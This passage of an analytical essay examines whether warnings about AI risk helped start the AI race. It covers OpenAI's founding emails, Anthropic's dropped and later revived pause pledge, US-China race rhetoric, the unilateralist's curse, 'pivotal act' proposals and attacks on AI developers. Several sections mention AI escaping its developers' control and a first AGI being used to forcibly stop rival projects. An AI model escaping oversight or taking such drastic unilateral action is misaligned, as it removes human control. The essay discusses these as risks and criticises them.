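A sceptic could explain all of these agreements without mentioning public alarm. The superpowers stopped testing in the atmosphere when they could continue underground, and both hoped to put pressure on China, whose programme Kennedy had considered attacking. Nixon gave up weapons that his advisers considered nearly useless. The INF Treaty let each side remove missiles that threatened it or its allies, and chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs. Public alarm did not produce an agreement when a government would have had to give up something it valued highly, as with the Baruch Plan or a ban on all nuclear tests.

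This explanation does not easily account for the timing of the test ban. The United States proposed a limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev kept rejecting it until 1963, although the technology for detecting tests in the atmosphere had existed all along. The Cuban crisis and the worsening quarrel between the Soviet Union and China both came shortly before he changed his mind, so neither fear nor interest fully explains the decision. The crisis also frightened the leaders, and their fear may have mattered more than the public's.

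Eisenhower and Gorbachev both cited public opinion in closed meetings, where they had less reason to flatter the public. Records of those meetings are therefore stronger evidence than the memoirs of politicians who wanted to look responsive. Military interests didn't decide the outcome either, because many of the officials responsible for defending those interests opposed the agreements. America's military chiefs were deeply sceptical of a test ban, and Reagan's defence secretary worried that the Soviets might accept the zero option. Public alarm changed what was in a leader's interest by threatening elections, budgets and alliances.

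But the public could put such pressure only on a government that depended on its support. Soviet leaders didn't face voters, and they seem to have cared mainly about public opinion in other countries. That gave both Stalin and Gorbachev a reason to respond to foreign opinion, but Stalin only talked about inspections while Gorbachev made a real concession, largely because the two men wanted different things.

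### What the lasting agreements had in common

| Agreement | What governments could keep | How rivals could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | No atomic weapons | International ownership and inspection | Never adopted |
| Test ban, 1963 | Underground tests | Instruments outside the rival's territory | The three signatories stopped atmospheric tests |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Defensive and medical research | No inspections | The Soviet Union violated it |
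| INF Treaty, 1987 | Most nuclear weapons | On-site inspections | Both sides destroyed their missiles, but the treaty ended in 2019 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Refrigerators and sprays using other chemicals | Trade reports and air samples | Countries phased out nearly all CFCs |

The agreements that worked required governments to give up something specific while keeping most of what they valued. Each side could also check on the other on terms it was willing to accept. Which terms were acceptable depended on politics as well as technology, since Gorbachev accepted inspectors whom Khrushchev had refused. In 1963 and 1987, a concrete proposal already existed when leaders became willing to agree, so alarm only had to produce the will to adopt it.

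Rivals also found it easier to agree when a danger harmed their own citizens no matter who caused it, as fallout and ultraviolet light did. In 1946, by contrast, most Americans thought the bomb protected them as long as nobody else had it. Warnings that AI could escape its developers' control resemble warnings about fallout, because the developers' own country would be in danger too. But nobody can yet measure the harm from superintelligence, the way people measured the harm from fallout by testing milk in 1959, because superintelligence doesn't exist.

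These patterns rest on very few cases, all of them famous, and people tend to remember alarms that ended in treaties and forget those that came to nothing. Many Americans were afraid in 1950, after the first Soviet test, and most supported building the hydrogen bomb. Other agreements needed little public alarm, such as the treaties that kept military bases out of Antarctica (1959) and nuclear weapons out of orbit (1967). The cases also aren't independent, because the same two governments dominated the four weapons negotiations. Soviet resistance to inspectors helps to explain the failure of the Baruch Plan, the gap in the test ban and the weakness of the biological weapons treaty. With a different government in Moscow, all three might have turned out differently even with the same level of public alarm.

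## Did warnings about AI help to start the race?

Leo Szilard feared a German atomic bomb and so helped to start the American bomb project. Critics say that, similarly, people who feared that AI would be dangerous founded today's leading AI companies to build it safely, and that those companies now race each other.

In February 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Yudkowsky was one of the first people to take superintelligence seriously, and he has long warned that it could kill everyone. In the full post, reprinted in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), Altman credited him with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind to get funding, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was needling a critic, so the post is weak evidence by itself, but other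 sources support parts of it.

### How three companies began

Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, reports that Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's co-founders and helped connect the company with Thiel, a technology investor. But Yudkowsky at first wanted to hasten superintelligence and turned against the idea later, so some of his influence may have come from enthusiasm about AI's power rather than warnings about its danger.

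The evidence about OpenAI is much better, because a lawsuit by its co-founder Elon Musk made the founders' private messages public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many of them. On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", and a month later added that safety should be "a first-class requirement".

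Altman was trying to win over Musk, who was rich and afraid of AI, so he had a reason to stress the danger. Musk's own fear seems real, though much of it was about who would control AI. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind, which Google had bought, was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Ten years later he told the jury that AI "could kill us all". He said OpenAI grew out of an argument in which Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist", someone biased towards his own species (Fortune (2026)). He also testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent, and that there was "no counterbalance", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

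The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not rule on whether OpenAI had stayed true to its founding purpose, according to Goldman (2026) in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

The emails also show that OpenAI, which was founded partly out of fear, quickly began to act as a competitor. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. When Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make counteroffers to OpenAI's first researchers, the founders raised the researchers' salaries by $100,000 each. By July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, the lead scientist, was arguing that OpenAI could build safe AGI only if it had the best results every year and an "overwhelming hardware advantage".

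Mistrust among people who shared these fears then produced more competitors. In September 2017 Sutskever warned Musk that the company structure they were negotiating could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) recounts that Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later launched a rival, xAI. After OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020, researchers alarmed by the company's pace left to start Anthropic, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

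### Why a worried person might build AI

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the fullest defence of this choice in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He assumes that many actors will be able to build powerful AI, and argues that how dangerous it is then depends heavily on the choices its builders make. A careful company at the frontier can develop safety methods that others copy, attract staff who care about safety, and tell the public what the risks are. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". He says that when new recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

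He also concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Whether a careful newcomer reduces the danger depends on which effect is larger. Suppose two companies are racing, each equally likely to win and each with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. A third company then joins, with the same chance of winning as the other two but only a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins.

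| What happens | Risk if an existing company wins | Risk if the newcomer wins | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newcomer stays out | 20% | – | 20% |
| It joins and nothing else changes | 20% | 10% | 17% |
| It joins, and the extra competition adds 5 points to every company's risk | 25% | 15% | 22% |
| As above, but the others copy its safeguards and cut their risk by 7 points | 18% | 15% | 17% |

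These numbers are invented, but they show what the two sides disagree about. Anthropic can point to the companies that copied it. It published a safety policy in 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. This shows that companies imitate each other's documents, but not that they became safer. Critics can point to the speed of AI development. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company, and that some of them say it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own more capable successors.

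Another weakness of the argument is that anyone can use it. Suppose the founders of all three companies believe that their own AI carries a 10% risk and everyone else's carries 20%. Each then has a sincere reason to join the race, and each will see the others joining as proof that someone careful has to be there. They can't all be right, and if each company's true risk is 20%, the founders have only added competition. People who doubt that they would be more careful than others have less reason to start such a company, so those who do start one will tend to be the people who most overrate their own care. Tan's "saviour premium" rests on the same belief that one would be more careful than others.

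A particular founder may still be right, since some companies are more careful than others, but the founder's sincerity is not much evidence either way.

### The pledge to pause alone

A careful developer is more reassuring if it will stop when the work becomes too dangerous. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's AI outgrew its safety procedures. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

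Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026 and gave three reasons in its announcement (Anthropic, 2026). Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. And some of the strictest safeguards, such as security good enough to stop the most capable foreign intelligence services, might be impossible for one company to achieve. Semafor reported that one executive had told Time it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

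The latest version, in force since 8 July 2026, makes the same case in terms that would suit a game theorist. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It recommends strict safeguards for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following them alone. It does promise to delay its work in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which roughly means AI that could replace its research staff or double the pace of AI progress:

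- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk. It will then delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good.

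This leaves out the most important situation in a race, when a reckless competitor is close behind. Anthropic's old pledge was to hold back whatever others did, but it has now in effect promised to play the trust game, holding back if the others do. It also wrote that the situation it feared, in which responsible developers stop and careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore ended the pledge because it expected a race, before it had to stop while careless developers carried on.

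However, Anthropic kept the right to pause whenever it saw fit, as it clarified in April 2026 after readers asked. On 10 November it said in a financial filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on the models it expected to build, not those it already had (Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). On 30 November Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Nolan describes a delay to training, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in the general release of new models. Amodei could extend the delay in January, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

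Nine months after Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause alone, it paused alone anyway. Under the pledge, rivals and the public would have known in advance what would make the company stop, but now they have to wait for its decision.

### How Washington came to talk of a race with China

American fears of losing an AI race to China date from July 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Musk sent a news report about the plan to his OpenAI colleagues with the comment "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Greg Brockman, another co-founder, agreed and outlined a path for OpenAI from non-profit to for-profit company to government project.

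Companies soon found the rivalry useful. Transformer describes the following cases, among others.

- In 2017 Altman sought billions of dollars of public money for OpenAI, telling American intelligence officials that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project" under way. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.
- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, under questioning by senators about a privacy scandal, warned that restricting American companies would let Chinese ones get ahead.
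- In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".
- In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on President Trump's AI plan, and used the rivalry to support every policy it asked for.

People worried about catastrophe also contributed to the race. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. Jason Matheny, one of the officials whose work led to the controls, had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford. After ChatGPT came out the next month, some officials began to believe that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever got it first. Transformer also names the think tanks that seem to have shaped the administration's thinking, two of which had funding from Open Philanthropy,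 the grant-maker Karnofsky co-founded. This is probably the clearest example of how concern about AI contributed to a race between states, although many of the same people also wanted safety rules.

But talk of a race continued after belief in imminent AGI faded. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in Trump's White House, called that belief "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then in charge of the administration's AI policy, thought America would win if the world ran on American technology. The administration's 2025 plan still opened by declaring a race for global dominance. Officials can evidently want to beat China without fearing superintelligence or even expecting it soon.

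### Is the race with China real?

In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that the rhetoric of an AI race could do harm even if nobody was racing. It could crowd out careful discussion of how to use AI well and push countries into a real race, in which they would neglect safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since called the race for decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling.

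China's published plans give him some support. Its main national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through the economy and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has made no concerted effort to gather the country's computing power in one place. A serious state project to build AGI would need to do that, and it would be harder to hide than the intention to build AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba do say they want to build AGI, but their companies spend far less than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

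Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took the opposite view in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that AI would be militarily decisive, that the Chinese Communist Party would realize this, and that "the free world's very survival is at stake". Amodei is much more worried about safety than most people who argue this way, but he also insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

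China's current plans don't refute Aschenbrenner's prediction, which was about what its leaders would do once they understood AGI. China's low spending is also ambiguous, since American export controls have made advanced chips scarce there. Both sides also have a stake in the debate. Aschenbrenner went on to start a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. Transformer's article draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it isn't independent support for his view.

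On this evidence, the two countries do compete in AI, but a Chinese state race to superintelligence is much less certain than many people in Washington assume. Their assumption may still affect China. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, one Chinese participant said the opening line of Trump's plan had made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

### Would the race have happened anyway?

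Companies were competing hard for AI researchers before most of those companies took the risk of catastrophe seriously. In February 2016 Brockman noted that Facebook's AI laboratory had verbally offered one researcher about $1.25 million a year. Zuckerberg, who ran Facebook, thought warnings like Musk's were "hysterical", and profit was enough reason for him to compete.

Computing was also getting cheaper. In 2017 Sutskever expected AI hardware to become ten times faster every year for the next four or five years. If he was right, a laboratory that started two years late could have run its first experiments a hundred times faster, making up some of the lost time. He was asking for money when he wrote this, so the figure may be too high, but the trend would still have attracted someone to AI development.

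Google and Facebook were not necessarily trying to build AGI in those years. Altman recalled that it was "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014", and that people were afraid to talk to him about it (Fortune (2025)). Many of those who did take the idea seriously had read or met Yudkowsky. If the warnings made a difference, it was probably by persuading a few talented and wealthy people to aim for AGI years before it was respectable.

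The success of ChatGPT in late 2022 is often described as the real start of the race, and as a purely commercial one. To argue from this that the warnings didn't matter, one has to assume that another company would have released something similar without OpenAI. That is likely, though nobody knows how much later. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design on which ChatGPT runs. Two months before ChatGPT came out, Altman wanted to release a small open model "before Stability or someone else does". In the same email, which Willison quotes, he told OpenAI's board that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. He may have feared a crowded race, or he may simply have wanted fewer competitors.

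The founders' emails are good evidence that fear was one of their motives, since they wrote many of them before there was much money to be made. But the emails can't show what the founders would have done without that fear. Altman and Musk were both ambitious and might have started AI companies for other reasons. Lawyers and OpenAI also chose which messages to publish, each to support their own side.

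Most likely, the warnings made the race to AGI start earlier and helped decide who would lead it, while profit made it as large as it is. Without the warnings, Google might have led for years with no close rival. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a long lead and fewer teams usually make a race safer. But the model assumes that the leader knows its AI could cause a disaster, and in 2015 mainly people who had listened to the warnings believed that.

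## Does fear of AI lead individuals and groups to drastic action on their own?

Someone who starts an AI company out of fear takes a step that affects everyone without asking their permission. The same is true of a laboratory that decides its AI is safe enough to release, and of a protester who decides to stop the laboratory by force. Each may sincerely want to protect humanity, but as more people become able to act alone, one of them is more likely to do something harmful by mistake.

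### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose that 1,000 people could each take some drastic step, that the step would do more harm than good, and that each person has a 0.1% chance of wrongly deciding to take it. The chance that all of them hold back is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so there is a 63% chance that someone acts. With 100 people the chance would be about 10%, and with 5,000 it would be over 99%. In general, if N people each have a chance p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one does is

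1 − (1 − p)^N.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. In their model, everyone wants what is best for all. Each person's estimate of a step's value is its true value plus a random error, and anyone whose estimate is above zero acts. The table shows the chance that somebody takes a harmful step, with harm measured in standard deviations of the error.

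| People able to act | Harm of 1 | Harm of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 97% | 3% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 74% |

A harm of 3 is so obvious that only about one person in 740 would misjudge it, but among 1,000 people someone probably will. The group's average opinion may be sensible, but that makes no difference because the person with the most mistaken opinion is the one who acts.

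One of the paper's examples is Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who later left the Manhattan Project. In 1939 he realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and told his colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues say this triggered the British bomb project. That probably gives Rotblat too much credit, since two other physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, separately worked out in 1940 that a bomb was feasible. But their work also illustrates the problem, because Rotblat's silence would have kept the secret only if everyone else who could discover it had stayed silent too.

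The curse can also prevent cooperation. Suppose five states would each gain one unit from a moratorium, but any of them can wreck it by refusing to join. If they judge independently, with errors of the same size as before, there is a 58% chance that at least one will wrongly think the moratorium harmful and stay out.

### Remedies, and the case for mavericks

Bostrom and colleagues suggest ways to counter the unilateralist's curse. People can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, though this may be impossible if they don't know who the others are or if the evidence is itself dangerous. They can also allow for the curse in their own judgement, so that someone who is tempted to act and sees that nobody else has should consider what the others' restraint implies about the step. If four people are equally able to act, and harmful steps are as common as helpful ones, the best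 rule in the model is to act only when the estimated benefit is greater than 1. The chance that at least one of them takes a step with a harm of 1 then falls from 50% to 9%, while the chance for a step with a benefit of 1 falls only from nearly 100% to 94%.

The third remedy is to leave the decision to the group, even while disagreeing with it. People could follow existing laws, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. In the model, a majority of five people would vote for a step with a harm of 1 only 3% of the time, but at least one of them would take it alone 58% of the time. Biologists did something like this in 1974, when a large group agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA (DNA that combines genes from different sources). The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

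One objection to deferring to others is that it can block good acts as well as bad ones. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong, so if Ellsberg had followed an imagined vote among them, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who were right and forget those who were wrong. They also suggest that the vote might include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted to see the papers. Including outsiders weakens their rule, because anyone determined to act can imagine a group of voters who would approve.

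The rule is more convincing for acts that nobody can undo, such as a killing or the release of an AI that escapes control, than for leaks. If a leak turns out to be unwise, a government can often limit the damage, and other people can judge the documents for themselves.

AI developers are in much the same position as the people in the model. If ten companies each have a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe enough to release, and their errors are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them will release it. Real companies also earn money by releasing AI, so their mistakes are likely to lean towards release. Their errors aren't independent either, since they use similar tests and hire from the same small group of researchers. This makes it less likely that just one company will get it wrong, but more likely that they all will.

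A company that wrongly decides to pause does less harm to others than one that wrongly releases a dangerous AI, because its rivals continue their work and it can resume its own later. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a better argument against releasing a dangerous AI alone than against pausing alone.

### Should the first safe AI stop all the others?

Some people who fear extinction argue that the first group to build safe AGI should use it to shut down every other project, by force if necessary, because another group will otherwise eventually build one that isn't safe. They call this a "pivotal act", meaning a single act large enough to avert disaster. Yudkowsky, who did much to spread the idea, thinks that any act powerful enough to work would be one people now consider politically unacceptable.

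The AI researcher Andrew Critch accepts that AGI could cause extinction and that the world must somehow stop unsafe projects. But in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch (2022) denies that the first group with AGI should stop them alone. A company would probably develop other surprising capabilities before AGI, and could demonstrate them to influential outsiders who hadn't believed the warnings. Those outsiders could then help bring in regulation.

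Critch's other objection is that the plan would do harm long before anyone carried it out. Staff who expected to act against the rest of the world would find it hard to work with other institutions, and would come to distrust each other as the team grew. Once they had a powerful AI, they would be under pressure to use it quickly, before a competitor could stop them. People change jobs, so rival companies would hear about the plan. Those companies would then see the race as winner-takes-all and might fear for their physical safety, so they would take more risks to win.

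Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable hardware in an emergency, such as when an AI has escaped onto the internet, but that AI developers shouldn't be the ones planning to use them.

Several readers replied that this assumes institutions will listen. One wrote that it does little good to call something the United Nations' job if nobody can persuade the United Nations to care. On this view, people who favour a pivotal act are just more pessimistic about politics, rather than making a logical mistake. The better plan then depends heavily on the chance of persuading governments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rival projects carry a 40% risk of catastrophe if nobody stops them, that a pivotal act carries a 20% risk of its own, and that governments would remove the danger once persuaded. A 75% chance of persuading them leaves a risk of 10%, so persuasion is the better plan.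 If the chance is only 10%, the remaining risk is 36%, and the pivotal act looks better.

But these numbers leave out Critch's point that the plan could add to the danger even if nobody carried it out, by frightening rivals into working less carefully. The reader who made the remark about the United Nations agreed, and added that publicly urging laboratories to take such steps, with no influence over what they do, might be the worst of both worlds.

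Another reader asked why a safe AI would have to shut anything down, since it could help people defend themselves, deter attacks or make it easier to reach agreements. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposed reaching safety through many acts by many people and institutions, which would take more coordination but less extreme risk-taking. According to a reader's summary of the exchange, Yudkowsky objected that an example in the essay, an "AI immune system", also needed politically unacceptable steps.

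Critch said he had met at least a dozen people who seriously favoured pivotal acts, but that the leading laboratories didn't seem to. He gave no example of such a plan making a rival speed up, but the founding of OpenAI offers some support for his argument, because Musk's suspicion that DeepMind wanted control was enough to make him help start a competitor.

### Threats and attacks on AI developers

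A few people who fear AI have been accused of threatening or attacking those who run AI laboratories. On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told staff to stay inside its San Francisco offices because of a threat. WIRED reported that the company believed a former member of the protest group Stop AI wanted to hurt its employees. OpenAI advised staff to remove their badges when leaving and to avoid wearing its logo. Stop AI said it had expelled the man after he assaulted another member and made statements renouncing non-violence. It also said it had warned the police about him.

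The most serious case came five months later. Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set a gate alight. Less than an hour later, police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building and kill the people inside. Nobody was hurt. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) alleges that he had travelled to the city to kill the chief executive of a major AI company. The criminal complaint doesn't name Altman or OpenAI, but Fortune (2026) reported that both confirmed they were the targets.

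The Molotov cocktail attack on the home of OpenAI's CEO is the clearest known case in which fear of extinction may have led to violence against an AI developer, based on writings attributed to the accused. The Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that police found a document on him that discussed AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction". In it he allegedly wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he must "lead by example". The document also listed names and addresses for several chief executives and investors, according to Local News Matters (2026).

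California prosecutors charged him with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard at the house. The state charges carry a sentence of 19 years to life. He also faces federal charges of damaging property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes firebombs. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder.

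In June, police were still trying to find out whether he had help. They were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout, according to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026). The call is thin evidence of a conspiracy. In July, a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Prosecutors must show there that they have enough evidence for a trial.

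His lawyer gave a different explanation, saying he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time, and accused the district attorney of oversimplifying the case. Both explanations could be true, since delusions often draw on real public fears. If he was psychotic, he isn't a good example of the unilateralist's curse as Bostrom and colleagues model it, because their model assumes ordinary errors of judgement. But whatever causes the errors, the chance that at least one person will act on one still rises with the number of people able to act.

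The attack is weak evidence of how frightened people in general behave. In a Quinnipiac poll, 73% of American adults said they were concerned about human survival, which amounts to nearly 200 million people. If each of them had only a one-in-100-million chance of attacking an AI developer in a given year, the chance of at least one attack would still be about 86%. As fear spreads, attacks could become more common even if almost everyone who is afraid remains peaceful. They could also become rarer if more of the people who are afraid found a lawful way to act on their fear.

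### Anger about data centres

On the night of 15 September 2026, about ten people smashed windows and sprayed graffiti at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, according to The Canadian Press' *Offices of Montreal-based artificial intelligence institute vandalized, one arrested* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists best known for warning about AI, founded the institute. Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, adds that vandals also hit the nearby building of an unnamed AI company. The word "ransack" seems too strong, since police described broken windows and graffiti but didn't mention anyone going inside. Officers arrested a 25-year-old woman nearby and later released her without conditions.

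Wilkins links the vandalism to "anxiety over an AI doomsday", but nobody has established the motive. One slogan on the wall was "burn the data centers", and people dislike data centres for many reasons. The next day, protesters shouted a similar slogan outside a Montreal conference for more than 6,500 technology and AI workers. Maari (2026), in *« On vit dans une dystopie »*, interviewed several of them. A woman from Sherbrooke objected to the noise, water use and electricity demand of a huge data centre planned about 600 metres from people's homes. She also opposed using such facilities for surveillance and choosing military targets. A climate activist said nobody was listening to people like him. Only a member of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, talked mainly about risks from advanced systems.

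Other actions against data centres have had little to do with fear of extinction from AI. In July 2026, members of Extinction Rebellion, a climate group whose name refers to the climate and the loss of species, pelted the site of a planned Microsoft data centre with balloons full of acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, according to *Climate Activists Pelt Microsoft Data Center With Balloons Full of Acid* (Wilkins, 2026). In November, about 100 people climbed into a Microsoft construction site in the Netherlands and hung up banners, according to *Protesters Break Into Microsoft Data Center Site To Campaign Against AI* (Walker, 2026).

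In the United States, the conflict has mostly taken place at local meetings. Wilkins reports that police have arrested scores of people there for protesting or defying officials, and that by mid-August 2026 opposition had threatened about $130 billion of data centre investment. After the attack on Altman's home, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that most Americans are pessimistic about AI, but generally for more immediate reasons, such as automation at work and damage to human relationships.

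These groups want different things. A town worried about its water or electricity bills may be satisfied if the company pays them or builds somewhere else. Someone who fears extinction gains nothing when a data centre moves to another state or country. A worker who fears losing a job to AI may have more reason to oppose a safe and capable system than a dangerous one that nobody can sell. These groups can agree to oppose the same data centre, but they would probably disagree about a treaty that made AI safer without reducing its use.

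Local opposition could still affect the race between countries. If it slows construction in the United States but not in China, American leaders may see it as a one-sided pause. They could accept a joint limit, or they could overrule local governments and cut corners elsewhere to catch up.

### Do radicals help their cause?

Groups that campaign on AI risk quickly condemned the attack on Altman's home. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, said violence and intimidation had no place in the debate about AI. PauseAI said the accused had no role in the group but had joined its online forum about two years earlier. He had posted about 34 messages there, none of which explicitly called for violence, although someone had flagged one as "ambiguous". Discord, the company that hosts the forum, banned him after the attack.

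These groups have moral reasons to oppose violence, and they also have to worry about its effect on their cause. Sociologists use the term "radical flank" for the part of a movement that wants more extreme changes or uses more extreme tactics than the rest. A radical flank may make the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or it may turn people against the whole movement.

Some experiments have found the first effect. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg had 2,772 people read about imaginary factions in the animal rights and climate movements. People supported a moderate faction more when the same movement also had a radical faction that used extreme tactics, such as destroying property, but not when the radicals merely had more extreme aims. The moderates seemed less radical in comparison,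 even though their description hadn't changed.

A study of a real protest found a similar result. In November 2022, the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the motorway around London for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. The researchers couldn't control who heard about the protest, so something else may have caused both changes. Blocking a road is also much less extreme than trying to kill someone, so the result may not apply to violent attacks.

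Other studies suggest the opposite. In *The activist's dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found through experiments that extreme protests, such as blocking roads or damaging property, reduced support for the movement behind them. Observers thought such protests immoral and identified less with the protesters. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Democrats, who were then more associated with civil rights, gained 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in counties near non-violent protests. Violent protests in 1968 probably moved 1.5% to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans.

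These findings can be reconciled because the studies measured different things. Simpson and colleagues measured support for a moderate faction that people could clearly tell apart from the radicals, while Feinberg and colleagues measured support for the movement that was protesting. Wasow measured votes, which also depend on what else voters fear. An extreme act may therefore help a well-known moderate group while hurting the cause as a whole. Most people can't name any group that campaigns on AI risk, let alone tell a moderate one from a radical one, so these groups are unlikely to benefit from the contrast. Campaigners who want slower AI also already have majority support in American polls, so they have less to gain from attention and more to lose.

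An attack could also make companies less willing to cooperate. Critch predicted that people who feared for their physical safety would take more risks to win. A laboratory that fears violence has good reason to hide where its staff and computers are, which would make it harder for outside inspectors to check its work. These effects are plausible, but a few incidents aren't enough to show whether they occur. The attack on Altman's home doesn't seem to have delayed any AI system, and even a successful attack on one executive would have left the company's competitors free to continue.

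### Who bears responsibility?

A violent person can exploit warnings of extinction, because almost any act that stopped a company from killing everyone could seem justified. Critics argue that the people who give these warnings should expect someone to draw this conclusion. Altman responded to the attack by asking people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", though he also wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified".

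The argument began well before the attack. In a 2023 essay for Time, Yudkowsky called for an international ban on large AI training runs and said that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Some readers accused him of encouraging violence. He answered that he was describing how states would enforce a treaty, as they enforce other laws, and that attacks by individuals would be wrong and wouldn't work. This is close to Critch's distinction between what humanity may do together and what one group may do alone. The distinction is real, but a frightened reader might forget that the airstrikes were meant to enforce a treaty.

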